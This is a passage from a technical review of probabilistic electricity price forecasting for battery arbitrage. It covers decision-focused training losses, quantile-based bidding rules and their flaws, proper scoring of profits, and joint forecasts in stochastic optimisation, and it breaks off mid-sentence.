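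Sometimes the decision problem leads to a standard training loss. A team in the 2024 Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition had to forecast and sell the output of wind and solar plants. In *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025), the team showed that if its forecast of the price difference was right on average, lost revenue depended mainly on the squared error of its power forecast. It therefore trained one power model on squared error for trading and another on pinball loss for the forecasting part of the competition.

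### Training on the decision itself

Decision-focused training uses the lost profit as the training loss. Let *p* be the list of actual prices, *m* the forecast prices and *v*\*(*m*) the schedule that would be best if *m* were correct. The loss is

$$\ell(m, p) = p^\top v^*(p) - p^\top v^*(m)$$

This loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas called the "smart predict, then optimise" loss, compares the forecast with perfect foresight for that day. On average, it exceeds the regret defined earlier by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast, so minimising one also minimises the other.

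The loss is awkward for training because most training algorithms adjust a model by following the slope of the loss, and this loss is flat except where it jumps. Suppose a lossless battery can charge at noon and discharge in the evening, or stay idle, and the evening price turns out to be 40 euros higher than the noon price. A forecast difference of either 5 or 35 euros leads to the right decision, so the loss is zero. If the forecast difference is below zero, the battery stays idle and the loss is 40 euros.

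Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced it with a convex surrogate. Let *z*(*p*) be the profit from the best schedule at prices *p*. For a profit that is linear in prices, the surrogate is

$$\ell_{+}(m, p) = z(2m - p) - 2\,m^\top v^*(p) + z(p)$$

It is convex in *m* because *z* is convex and the other terms are linear or constant. It is also never smaller than the lost profit. The schedule *v*\*(*m*) earns at most *z*(2*m* − *p*) at prices 2*m* − *p*, and it earns at least as much as *v*\*(*p*) at prices *m*, so

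$$z(2m - p) \ge 2\,m^\top v^*(m) - p^\top v^*(m) \ge 2\,m^\top v^*(p) - p^\top v^*(m)$$

For the battery with an actual difference of 40 euros, the surrogate loss is zero if the forecast *m* is at least 20 and 40 − 2*m* if it is lower. A forecast of 5 therefore has a loss of 30, which pushes the model away from the point where the decision would change.

*Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage* (2023) derived a surrogate loss of this type for storage and showed that it is convex in the predicted prices. Convexity makes the loss much easier to minimise but doesn't guarantee the right decision.

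Suppose the evening price is 10 euros below the noon price on 60% of days and 40 above it on the rest, and the forecaster cannot tell these days apart. The battery's owner should trade every day, for an average profit of 10 euros. Minimising squared error gives a forecast of 10, so the owner trades. The expected surrogate loss is lowest at a forecast of −5, so the owner does not trade and misses the 10 euros. Elmachtoub and Grigas's guarantee that the surrogate leads to the right decision assumes that outcomes are symmetric around their mean, but electricity prices with occasional spikes are not.

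### When separate training is better

Training on the decision helps most when the model is too simple to describe prices correctly. Suppose cloudy, mixed and sunny days are equally common, and the forecaster has to use a straight line that changes by the same amount from cloudy to mixed as from mixed to sunny. The expected evening price minus the noon price might be:

| Type of day | True expected difference | Least-squares forecast | Decision-trained forecast |
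|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | −€10 | −€25 | −€70 |
| Mixed | −€10 | €20 | −€20 |
| Sunny | €80 | €65 | €30 |

With the least-squares forecast, the owner wrongly trades on mixed days and earns an average of 23.33 euros a day. The decision-trained forecast is much less accurate, but the owner who uses it trades only on sunny days and earns 26.67 euros.

If the model is correct, however, minimising squared error makes better use of the data than maximising past profit. Suppose a published estimate of tomorrow's price difference is too high by an unknown constant, and actual differences vary around the corrected estimate with a standard deviation of 20 euros. With a year of data, least squares typically finds the constant to within about 1 euro, because it uses all 365 days. An owner who chooses the correction with the highest past profit learns mainly from days when the decision was close. If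 the estimates are spread evenly over a range of 100 euros, the owner's typical error is about 4 euros. The average regret is then about 14 times as large as with least squares, though still less than 10 cents a day.

Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao proved more generally that estimating the distribution first leads to lower regret than training on the decision, if the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data. Training on the decision can lead to lower regret when the model cannot represent the true distribution.

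A decision-trained forecast can also fail when the asset changes. In the example with three types of day, suppose the battery now costs 40 euros per cycle. Trading on sunny days is still worth 40 euros, but the decision-trained forecast for those days is only 30, so the owner never trades. The least-squares forecast now gives the right decision on every type of day. The owner could retrain the decision-trained model, but would have to do so whenever the costs or the battery changed.

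Maciejowska and colleagues (2025) note that many companies cannot retrain their forecasts because they buy them from outside. Generation, trading and risk departments may also share one forecast while facing different costs. According to the paper, some decision-focused methods have brought less economic value than ordinary training and needed much more computing.

One compromise is to train a model for both forecast accuracy and the quality of the resulting decision. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) does this with a model that generates possible price paths for a trader choosing when to sell. The chosen period is the one that is best on the most paths. The training loss combines the energy score with a penalty based on the gap between the chosen period and the one that was actually best. The two parts have equal weight, which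 gave the better balance between statistical and economic performance in preliminary experiments.

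## Quantile-based trading rules and the profits they report

A backtest can show the value of a probabilistic price forecast only if the trading rule uses more than one number for each hour. The most popular rule for batteries turns quantiles into price limits, so the owner won't buy at an unusually high price or sell at an unusually low one. For several years, researchers have compared forecasts by the profits this rule earns. But the limits are often a poor way to trade, and with this rule an owner can earn more from a forecast that greatly exaggerates the uncertainty than from the true distribution.

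### The rule step by step

Bartosz Uniejewski introduced the battery version in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023), and Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, describe it in detail. Each day, the owner follows these steps:

1. Pick the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts.
2. Choose a prediction interval. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.
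3. Offer to buy in the cheap hour at no more than the upper end of its interval, and to sell in the expensive hour for no less than the lower end of its interval.
4. If the auction accepts only one of the two orders, rebalance the battery the next day with an extra order at any price.

Suppose the median forecasts are 50 and 100 euros per megawatt-hour, and each price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With an 80% interval, the owner offers to buy for at most 62.82 euros and sell for at least 87.18. If the prices turn out to be 58 and 104, the auction accepts both orders, and the owner pays 58 and receives 104. The limits determine whether a trade happens, but not its price. If the prices turn out to be 66 and 104, the auction accepts only the order to sell.

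The owner keeps spare energy and spare room in the battery to cope with such one-sided days. Serafin and Uniejewski model a 2.5-megawatt-hour battery that trades one megawatt-hour at a time, and its owner aims to end each day with one megawatt-hour in store. After a day with only a sale, the battery is empty and the owner buys an extra megawatt-hour the next day. After a day with only a purchase, the owner sells an extra one the next day. If the two prices are independent, exactly one order goes through on 18% of days with an 80% interval and on 42% of days with a 40% interval. With narrow intervals, the profit therefore depends heavily on these extra orders, which have no price limit.

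### Variants

The versions that Hirsch and Ziel list differ mainly in how the owner deals with one-sided days. In the earliest, by Uniejewski and Weron (2021), the rejected volume goes to the balancing market. Most later studies use the extra order in the next day's auction. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski do this in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) and assume that one megawatt is too little to move the price. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to German prices and ignores transaction costs.

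In 2023, Marcjasz and colleagues added the condition that the trader places the orders only if the selling limit is above the buying limit, which guarantees a positive price gap when both orders go through. This rule can be extremely cautious. If the standard deviations in the example are 20 euros instead of 10, the 80% intervals give a buying limit of 75.63 and a selling limit of 74.37, so the trader places no orders. Yet the expected gap is 50 euros, and if the two prices have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a negative gap is less than one in 10,000.

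O'Connor and colleagues (2025) use quantiles to choose the hours, not to set limits. Their simplest strategy, TS-1, picks a buying hour *b* and a later selling hour *s* to maximise

$$\eta\, q_s(\alpha) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, q_b(1-\alpha)$$

Here *q*ₛ(α) is a low quantile of the selling price, *q*_b(1 − α) is a high quantile of the buying price, and η is the share of energy retained each time the battery charges or discharges. The trader then places both orders without price limits, so one-sided days cannot happen. TS-2 adds trades in the balancing market, and TS-3 accounts for how fast the battery can change its output.

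*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) keeps the price limits but links the two orders, so that the auction accepts both or neither. Hirsch and Ziel make the same assumption in their analysis, because days when the auction accepts only one order make the distribution of profits intractable.

### Does a better CRPS lead to better bids?

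The CRPS averages the losses from many decisions, while the trading rule uses only the median and two other quantiles. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, tested whether a combination of forecasts that minimises the CRPS also gives the most profitable bids. They combined forecasts of German prices from either four or six of twelve models, for the 554 days from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2020. One method gave every model in the combination the same weight. The other, CRPS learning, updated the weights over time, separately for each quantile, to minimise the CRPS.

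CRPS learning produced the most accurate combination, with an average pinball loss of 1.259 against 1.269 for the same models with equal weights. The difference is less than 1% but statistically significant. (Nitka and Weron call these figures the CRPS, but as Lipiecki and Weron note, they lack the factor of 2.) The ranking by profit was mostly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, especially with narrow intervals. Nitka and Weron suggest that equal weights earned more because they gave better forecasts of the lowest few percentiles, which helped early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

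Nitka and Weron conclude that CRPS learning does not raise profits enough to justify its extra computing time. The method takes about 500 times as long as equal weighting, but still less than 20 seconds on a laptop for the whole test period, so the lack of extra profit is a better reason not to use it than the computing time.

Nitka and Weron's profit scale also makes the forecasts look better than they were. It sets 0% at a loss of 21,425 euros, the result of the worst possible trades, and 100% at a profit of 13,587 euros, the result of perfect foresight. On this scale, the combined forecasts scored between 80% and 96%, and a trader who always bought in hour 3 and sold in hour 19 would have scored 84%. If 0% instead means leaving the battery idle, the combined forecasts scored between 48% and 90%, and the fixed hours scored 59%. At least one combination therefore earned less than the fixed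 hours, which required no forecast, although Nitka and Weron chose those hours in hindsight.

Serafin and Uniejewski tested which statistical measure is best for picking a profitable model, using nine forecasting models and German prices from 2015 to 2023. For each of six measures, they selected the model that had scored best over the previous 30 days, repeating the selection daily, and the trader used that model's forecasts for the next day's orders. Three of the measures were the pinball loss in the buying hour, in the selling hour and in both, and a fourth averaged the loss over all hours and quantiles. The other two measured how often prices fell inside the intervals, either over all hours or only where the trader's limits were.

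The last of these measures gave the highest profit per megawatt-hour at almost every interval width from 50% to 98%. It counts a day as a success if the price in the cheap hour is below the buying limit and the price in the expensive hour is above the selling limit, which is exactly when the auction accepts both orders. The measure therefore reflects how the trading rule works more than how accurate the forecast is. It probably helps because, when the auction accepts only one order, the owner has to trade at any price the next day. Among the measures based on pinball loss, the average over all hours and quantiles did best, even though the rule uses only a few of them.

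Serafin and Uniejewski left out total profit because the models lead to different trading volumes. Profit per megawatt-hour has the same drawback as profit per trade, so their results don't show which measure would have earned the owner the most money.

### Limits compared with unlimited orders

Early evidence favoured quantile-based bids. Nitka and Weron report that Uniejewski and Weron's 2021 strategies earned 5% to 19% more in the Polish day-ahead market than a strategy based on point forecasts alone.

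Lipiecki and Weron's newer and larger backtest had the opposite result. It covers Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, with a one-megawatt-hour battery and a cost of 25 euros per cycle. Nine of the eleven models are versions of foundation models, which were trained on large, varied datasets and used without retraining. In all 33 combinations of model and market, orders without limits earned more than orders with limits at any of the five interval widths. Limits from a 90% interval reduced total profit by 4% to 21%, and limits from a 50% interval reduced it by 26% to 54%.

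These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones. In the 2021 version, a rejected order went to the balancing market, so the limit helped the company choose between two markets. In the 2026 version, a rejected pair of orders earns nothing.

The best forecasting model also depends on the limits. The table gives total German profits for two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-TS-3, and for a neural network that predicts the parameters of each hour's price distribution:

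| | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 9.15 | 9.33 | 10.70 |
| No limits | €131,919 | €132,716 | €130,434 |
| 90% interval | €121,026 | €125,903 | €122,825 |
| 70% interval | €99,013 | €105,989 | €104,520 |
| 50% interval | €80,768 | €85,416 | €86,123 |

TabPFN-3 had the best CRPS in all three markets, but it earned less than TabPFN-TS-3 with every interval. The neural network earned the most with the 60% and 50% intervals in all three markets, despite its worse CRPS. Lipiecki and Weron interpret narrow intervals as caution and conclude that the network suits traders with less tolerance for risk. The network may instead have had looser limits. With an 80% interval in Germany, the auction would have accepted its orders on 1,346 of 1,826 days, more often than TabPFN-3's. Lipiecki and Weron warn that profits from this rule are not a proper score.

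Limits did raise the average profit on each completed trade, because they prevented some large losses. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, try to avoid those losses without price limits. They build a joint forecast from past errors, keeping each day's 24 errors together, and calculate a profit distribution for each of the 276 possible pairs of hours. The owner picks the pair with the highest median profit but stays out of the market if the probability of a loss reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the owner places both orders without limits.

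They tested this in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. When trading cost nothing beyond the energy losses, the probabilistic forecasts had no clear advantage, with the best method earning slightly more than a point forecast in Germany and slightly less in Spain. At a cost of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, that method earned about 3% more in Germany and 9% more in Spain than trading on a point forecast and skipping days with a negative expected profit. (The paper gives these gains as 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points of the perfect-foresight profit.) It also reduced risk, raising the 5% quantile of daily profit from −21.77 to −13.82 euros on days when the German battery traded.

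The optimiser's curse probably inflates the gain in profit, because Weron and Maciejowska report each method's profit at the threshold that earned the most during the test period, and the point forecast had no similar setting to adjust.

### Why a forecast that is too wide can earn more

Hirsch and Ziel's Proposition 1 splits the expected profit from linked orders with limits into two factors. Let *A* be the event that the buying price is at or below its limit and the selling price is at or above its limit. Without energy losses, the expected profit is

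$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[P_s - P_b \mid A]$$

An overdispersed forecast (wider than the true distribution) leads to looser price limits on the orders. The auction then accepts the orders more often, but the extra trades have higher buying prices or lower selling prices, which reduces the average profit per trade. Whether total profit rises depends on the prices and the quantile level. A forecast that is too narrow has the opposite effects.

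In one of their simulated settings, the prices are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 100 euros and standard deviations of 10. Suppose the owner sets the buying limit at the 70% quantile and the selling limit at the 30% quantile. The following averages come from forecasts with the right means but different standard deviations:

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Days traded | Profit per trading day | Profit per day overall |
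|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 6.1 | 36% | €62.8 | €22.9 |
| €10 (true) | 5.6 | 49% | €59.9 | €29.4 |
| €20 | 6.6 | 73% | €55.4 | €40.3 |
| €30 | 8.3 | 89% | €52.5 | €46.6 |
| Extremely wide | Very large | 100% | €50.0 | €50.0 |

With the true forecast, the buying limit is 55.24 euros and the selling limit is 94.76. The owner trades on 49% of days and earns about 29 euros a day. If the forecast is so wide that the auction accepts every order, the owner earns 50 euros a day. A forecaster whose pay depended on these profits would therefore do best to report a forecast this wide. Exaggerating the uncertainty in only one of the hours also raises the average profit, to about 38 euros a day if the buying limit is high enough that the buying order is always accepted and the selling limit stays at 94.76.

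The earlier proof that profit is a proper score does not apply here, because the owner doesn't take the best action under the forecast. Under the true forecast, the expected gap is 50 euros, so it makes no sense to refuse to buy at 56 because such a price is somewhat unusual.

The best limits depend on what the electricity is worth in the other hour. For linked orders and independent prices, the owner should buy at any price up to

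$$q_b^* = \mathbb{E}[P_s \mid P_s \ge q_s]$$

which is the expected selling price when that order also goes through. In the example, the best buying limit is almost exactly 100 euros and the best selling limit almost exactly 50. Both are five standard deviations from the expected price in their own hour, so they would hardly ever stop a trade.

### When prices move together

The rule sets each limit from the distribution for a single hour, so it ignores the link between prices in different hours. Suppose the limits are again 55.24 and 94.76, and cold weather raises the prices from 50 and 100 to 65 and 115. The gap is still 50 euros, but the auction rejects the order to buy. On a mild day with prices of 35 and 85, it rejects the order to sell.

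Hirsch and Ziel simulated this with means of 90 and 100 euros, standard deviations of 20, and three different correlations. For limits at the 70% and 30% quantiles of the true distributions, the average results are:

| Correlation | Days traded with quantile limits | Profit with quantile limits | Profit with no limits | Profit with a limit on the price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | €14.6 | €10.0 | €17.0 |
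| 0.4 | 44% | €11.0 | €10.0 | €14.6 |
| 0.8 | 41% | €6.7 | €10.0 | €11.5 |

With quantile limits, a higher correlation leads to fewer trades and lower profits, even though it makes the price gap steadier, which should suit a cautious owner. At a correlation of 0.8, the owner would do better with no limits.

The last column is for linked orders that go through whenever the selling price is at least as high as the buying price. Hirsch and Ziel note that the power exchange EPEX offers a similar order, the "loop bid". EPEX accepts or rejects both parts of the bid together, depending on their total cash flow. An owner with trading costs could require a price gap large enough to cover them, which would rule out a loss without refusing any profitable trade. The owner doesn't need a quantile forecast to set that limit, though a joint forecast could still help in choosing the hours.

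The TS-1 strategy has the same weakness, because it combines a bad buying price with a bad selling price as if the two always came together. When Weron and Maciejowska built profit forecasts from separate hourly quantiles, treating the hours as independent, the 95% intervals contained between 96.4% and 98.4% of actual profits, so the forecasts overstated the risk. In Hirsch and Ziel's own backtest, too, the auction would have accepted both orders less often than independence implies.

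### What the profits can still show

In defence of the rule, real traders do place orders with price limits, and limits can be valuable. In the simulation with uncorrelated prices and a small expected gap, quantile limits raised the average profit from 10 to 14.6 euros. If the auction links the orders, the limits also guarantee a minimum gap on every completed trade, even when the forecast is badly wrong. But an owner could demand the same minimum gap directly, and would then refuse fewer trades.

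Another possible reply is that each trader can tune the quantile level to their own appetite for risk. Even the direction of this setting is disputed. Lipiecki and Weron treat a wide interval as the riskier choice because the auction accepts more trades. Nitka and Weron describe it as the more cautious one, because it worsens the worst case that their trader checks before placing any orders. (Their formula for this check uses the median forecasts, which do not depend on the width of the interval.)

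Tuning the quantile levels can raise the rule's profits, but it makes them less useful for judging forecasts. With means of 90 and 100 euros, standard deviations of 20 and no correlation, the best levels are about 80% for buying and 20% for selling, and the true forecast then earns 15.4 euros a day. At levels of 70% and 30%, it earns 14.6, while a forecast with 1.5 times the true standard deviation earns 15.3. At 90% and 10%, the true forecast earns 14.4, while one with two thirds of the true standard deviation earns 15.4. Tuning the levels to past profits therefore also corrects for a forecast that is always too wide or too narrow. The profits can then still show whether the forecast picks good hours and is wider on the right days, but not whether its stated probabilities are correct.

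Large differences in forecast quality do affect profits in practice. Hirsch and Ziel tested the rule on German prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023, with seven models and a 10-megawatt-hour battery. A group of regression models with a CRPS of 10.8 earned the highest total profits. A forecast that drew at random from past prices, with a CRPS of 56.3, earned the least at every interval width. Between these extremes, profits tracked CRPS less reliably. A forecast based on the previous week's prices earned about as much as a regression model whose CRPS was less than half as large. With narrow intervals, the models with the highest profit per megawatt-hour were not the ones with the best CRPS.

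The three best-scoring models had the same distribution for each hour and differed only in how they linked the hours. The two that modelled the correlations had an energy score of 62.7, better than the 65.0 of the one that assumed independence. The quantile-based rule gives the same hours, limits and profit for all three.

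## Joint price forecasts in battery and portfolio optimisation

A stochastic program can use the links between prices in different hours, which quantile-based rules ignore. It takes a joint forecast, given as simulated price paths, and finds the schedule with the highest expected profit or the best average result on bad days. In the studies that have tried this, joint forecasts clearly helped owners limit their risk. They helped less with average profit, and some of the reported gains may come from more accurate forecasts of the expected price or from a trading threshold the researchers chose in hindsight.

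### Seven models and one battery

Hirsch and Ziel tested a stochastic program with the same seven forecasting models, German prices and 10-megawatt-hour battery that they used for the quantile-based rule. They trained the models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the following five years. The battery keeps 95% of the energy each time it charges or discharges. It takes one, two or four hours to charge and is limited to one or two cycles a day. Its owner maximises either expected profit or the CVaR, which here is the average profit over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of outcomes.

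The simplest model draws past days at random. Another takes last week's prices and adds past errors. Two models use a linear regression; one reuses whole days of past errors, and the other draws errors from a normal distribution. The last three use a more flexible regression, in which the effect of demand depends on fuel and carbon prices, and differ only in how they model the dependence between hours.

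| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Days below the forecast 10% quantile of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random past days | 56.3 | 291.1 | 7% |
| Last week's prices, past errors | 29.2 | 160.6 | 40% |
| Linear regression, past errors | 13.5 | 79.2 | 32% |
| Linear regression, normal errors | 13.2 | 77.3 | 22% |
| Flexible regression, independent hours | 10.8 | 65.0 | 22% |
| Flexible regression, linked hours | 10.8 | 62.7 | 16% |
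| Flexible regression, links vary by weekday | 10.8 | 62.7 | 16% |

The last column is for a four-hour battery with two cycles a day, whose owner maximises the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. With a calibrated forecast of profit, the figure would be about 10%. (One caption in the paper gives these deviations the opposite sign, but that reading would require a negative share of days.)

When the owner maximised expected profit, the flexible regressions earned the most and also had the best CRPS and energy scores. The links between hours could not affect profit here, because all three versions have the same expected prices and so lead to the same schedule.

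The energy score is also barely sensitive to those links. Modelling them improved it by less than 4%, but improved the variogram score, which compares the simulated price differences between hours with the actual ones, by 21%.

### Why profit cannot single out the true forecast

A score based on profit is rarely strictly proper, and Hirsch and Ziel's Proposition 2 extends this earlier point to batteries. Two different joint forecasts can have the same best schedule, whether the owner maximises expected profit or the CVaR, and the owner then earns the same profit every day with either one. If one of them is the true distribution, comparing profits will not distinguish it from the other, however much data there is. Hirsch and Ziel state the result for forecasts that rank all pairs of buying and selling hours in the same order, but the forecasts only need to agree on the best schedule.

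They compare the optimisation to a weighted score that counts only some hours. In the existing theory of weighted scores, the weights depend only on the outcome, but here the weights also depend on the forecast, because the forecast determines when the battery trades.

A company with one battery and no plans to change it could reasonably choose its forecast by profit alone. Hirsch and Ziel think a strictly proper score is safer for a company whose assets may change. They recommend looking at proper scores, decision quality and profits together, and using any disagreement among them as a clue to what is wrong with a model. They also point out that profits don't reflect all of a forecaster's skill, because the benefit of a good decision not to trade doesn't show up in them.

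### How overconfidence can raise profits

For risk-averse owners, better scores no longer went with higher profits. When the owner maximised the CVaR over the worst 10% or 25% of outcomes, the linear regression with past errors earned the highest total profit, although the three flexible models had better scores. It also badly underestimated the risk, as the owner's profit fell below the forecast 10% quantile on almost one day in three instead of one in ten.

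Those two facts are probably related. Suppose a day's trade has an expected profit of 20 euros with a standard deviation of 20, and profits are normally distributed. The trade loses about 15 euros on average over the worst 10% of days, so an owner who maximises this average (the CVaR) leaves the battery idle. If a forecast wrongly gives a standard deviation of 10, the predicted average over those days is a gain of about 2 euros, so the owner trades and earns 20 euros a day on average. The owner therefore earns more with the overconfident forecast than with the correct one, but profit falls below the overconfident forecast's 10% quantile on 26% of days.

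In this setting, total profit is not even a proper score. The earlier proof required the owner to maximise the quantity the score measures, but this owner maximises the CVaR. Ranking forecasts by the total profits of risk-averse traders tends to reward forecasts that understate the risk.

The two linear regressions show how little the usual scores reveal about this. Their CRPS values differ by about 2%, but profit fell below the forecast 10% quantile on 32% of days with one and 22% with the other. Drawing past days at random led to very cautious schedules, with low profits but surprisingly high Sharpe ratios. (Days when the battery stays idle cannot fall below a forecast of zero, so this measure of calibration favours cautious models.)

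The flexible regression with linked hours earned the most under the mildest CVaR, which averages over the worst half of outcomes. For one- and two-hour batteries, however, the linear regression with past errors gave better-calibrated risk forecasts.

### Cross-scoring

An owner cannot compare models by how closely their predicted CVaR matches the profits that followed, because each model predicts the result of its own schedule, and a cautious schedule is easier to predict than a bold one. The CVaR also has no proper score on its own, only a joint one with the quantile that separates the bad days from the rest.

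Hirsch and Ziel deal with both problems by cross-scoring:

1. Take the schedule that one model recommends.
2. Use every model to forecast the distribution of profit from that schedule.
3. Score all these forecasts against the actual profits, using the joint score for the quantile and the CVaR.
4. Repeat this for the other models' schedules and test whether the differences are significant.

If other models predict the results of a schedule significantly better than the model that recommended it, the owner has reason to distrust the schedule. The method covers only the hours in which the schedule trades, so it cannot reveal a better trade that the model missed.

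The flexible regressions gave the best predictions of the results of every model's schedules. For one- and two-hour batteries, the version with independent hours and the linked version each predicted the results of the other's schedules better than the other did. The optimiser's curse may explain this. A model's errors help determine which schedule seems best, so its prediction for that schedule is likely to be too favourable, while the other model's errors play no part in the choice.

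The model that draws random past days did surprisingly well given its poor CRPS. For very risk-averse owners, it gave good predictions even for the schedules based on the linear regressions.

### One trade or several

Most battery studies allow one purchase and one sale a day. Hirsch and Ziel compared this rule with one that allows up to 24 bids. The results were identical for a one-hour battery whose owner maximises expected profit, because it is best to put the whole volume into the most profitable pair of hours. A risk-averse owner earned more with several bids and left the battery idle on fewer days.

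Suppose two possible trades have independent profits, each with a mean of 20 euros and a standard deviation of 15. If the owner put the whole volume into one of them, they would lose about 6 euros on average over the worst 10% of days, so they leave the battery idle rather than trade. If they put half into each, the expected profit is still 20 euros, but the standard deviation falls to 10.6 and they gain about 1 euro on average over the worst 10% of days.

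The extra bids helped most when the forecasts were random past days or came from the flexible regression that treats hours as independent. These forecasts were poor or ignored the links between hours, but the extra bids let owners spread risk over several trades. Studies that allow only one trade a day therefore exaggerate the benefit of modelling those links, at least for risk-averse owners.

### Scoring the event behind the decision

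Another approach is to score only the event on which the decision depends, as Vogler and Ziel proposed in *Event-based evaluation of electricity price ensemble forecasts* (2021). The simulated paths give a probability that the event occurs, and that probability is scored instead of the whole joint distribution. For a German renewable producer whose subsidy depends on runs of negative prices, the event could be six negative hours in a row. A forecaster can be judged on that event even if the simulated evening prices are poor.

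The choice of event and score still matters. Hirsch and Ziel scored the probabilities that each hour would be the cheapest of the day, the second cheapest and so on. By the Brier score for these ranks, the linear regression with past errors (0.934) was slightly worse than random past days (0.931), although its CRPS was less than a quarter as large. But the Brier score doesn't depend on how close a wrong rank is to the right one. The ranked probability score does, and by that score the regression was much better, at 1.75 against 2.91. Mistaking the second-cheapest hour for the cheapest usually costs a battery owner little, so the ranked probability score seems more relevant.

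### What joint forecasts added in Germany and Spain

Weron and Maciejowska tested their trading rule, which picks hours by median profit and limits the probability of a loss, with several joint forecasts and compared the results with those of a point forecast from a similar regression. The battery holds one megawatt-hour, and the test runs from 2022 to 2024. The "repeated splits" method randomly divides the past year's data many times, each time fitting the regression on one part and collecting its errors on the other. Another version averages forecasts from training windows of different lengths.

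The table gives profits as percentages of the perfect-foresight profit, with and without an operating cost of 40 euros per megawatt-hour. Energy-intensive companies in Germany paid about that much in grid fees in 2024.

| Forecast | Germany, no cost | Germany, €40 | Spain, no cost | Spain, €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed hours | 49.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | −150.2% |
| Point forecast, trade every day | 90.4% | 80.4% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
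| Point forecast, skip expected losses | 90.4% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 61.4% |
| Same regression with its own past errors | 90.0% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 64.1% |
| Hourly quantiles, averaged | 88.6% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 61.6% |
| Repeated splits | 90.2% | 84.3% | 87.0% | 63.4% |
| Repeated splits, averaged | 90.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 67.0% |

Without operating costs, the distributions added almost nothing. With perfect foresight, trading was profitable on more than 99% of days, so the owner only had to choose which hours to trade in, and expected prices are enough for that.

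Trading on the best joint forecast earned about 1,600 euros more than trading on the point forecast in Germany over the three years, and about 1,400 more in Spain, at a cost of 40 euros. But a risk-neutral owner who can only trade a fixed volume or stay idle needs to know only the expected profit, so there is no theoretical reason for the rest of the distribution to help.

A limit on the probability of loss can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a trade has a 60% chance of gaining 10 euros and a 40% chance of losing 5. Its expected profit is 4 euros, but an owner who rejects any trade with a loss probability of 30% or more would turn it down. The same owner would accept a trade with a 75% chance of gaining 4 euros and a 25% chance of losing 20, although it loses 2 euros on average.

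### Where the gain may have come from

The published results allow a rough analysis of the gain. One of the joint forecasts uses the same regression as the point forecast, fitted to the same year of data, and adds the regression's past errors to its predictions. If Weron and Maciejowska fitted the regression by least squares, these errors average zero, so the mean simulated profit equals the profit that the point forecast predicts. Any difference in earnings then comes from how the owner uses the forecast.

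At a cost of 40 euros, that difference accounted for 0.7 of the 2.5 percentage points gained in Germany and 2.6 of the 5.5 gained in Spain. The remaining 1.7 and 2.9 points came from changes to the forecast, such as averaging over training windows. Point forecasts can also be averaged, but the study did not include an averaged point forecast as a benchmark.

In Spain, averaging raised profit by 3.5 points with repeated splits but lowered it by 3.3 points with another method, which reuses errors from the last 182 days. Changes this large in opposite directions suggest that luck played a part in the ranking.

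Overestimated price spreads could explain why skipping more days increased profit. The owner with the point forecast traded on 92% of days in Germany and 75% in Spain. With the best joint forecast, the owner traded on 81% and 63%, much closer to the shares under perfect foresight. If the whole gain came from trading less often, the owner with the point forecast must have lost an average of about 14 euros a day on the roughly 120 extra days traded in Germany, even though the forecast predicted a profit.

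The optimiser's curse would produce this kind of error, because the owner picks the pair of hours with the highest predicted profit out of 276. Suppose that on a bad day five pairs are worth considering. Each has a true expected profit of −10 euros, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 euros. The highest of the five predictions averages about +7 euros, and the owner trades on 77% of such days. Requiring a predicted profit of at least 10 euros would cut this to 38%.

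A loss-probability limit works as a safety margin of this kind. For normally distributed profits, a loss probability below 30% means an expected profit of more than about half a standard deviation. The margin therefore grows with price uncertainty, which may make it better than a fixed one. Measuring any advantage would require comparing the joint forecast with a point forecast that has its own margin, with both the loss limit and that margin chosen on earlier data. Weron and Maciejowska chose the loss limit on the test period.

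The use of medians is a less likely source of the gain. Without operating costs, the owner traded almost every day, so the results depended on how the hours were chosen. In that case, the regression with its own past errors earned 0.3 points less than the point forecast in Germany and 0.9 less in Spain. This fits the theory that a risk-neutral owner should use the mean.

The study's evidence on risk is more convincing. At a cost of 40 euros, all seven probabilistic methods improved the 5% quantile of profit on trading days in both countries. The best method raised it from −27.88 to −21.42 euros in Spain, and the German improvement was slightly larger. A bigger margin on the point forecast would probably have removed some of these losses too, but the owner would have had to guess which days were risky.

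Weron and Maciejowska also stress the links between hours. In Germany, the averaged hourly quantiles had a slightly better CRPS for prices than the averaged repeated splits (16.2 against 16.4), but a worse one for profits over all pairs of hours (16.1 against 14.3), because treating the hours as independent exaggerates the risk. When trading cost 40 euros, a user of the hourly quantiles also earned about 3,000 euros less over the three years. Most of this shortfall probably came from a worse choice of hours rather than a worse estimate of risk, since it was already about 2,500 euros without trading costs, when the loss limit hardly mattered.

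### Splitting sales between two markets

A company with wind and solar farms faces uncertain output as well as uncertain prices. Maciejowska and Nitka (2026), in *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets*, used an earlier version of the repeated-splits method to forecast both together. The company offers a share *q* of its predicted output ŷ in the day-ahead auction. It sells whatever else it produces in the intraday market, or buys what it is missing there. With actual output *Y* and an operating cost of *c* per megawatt-hour, its profit is

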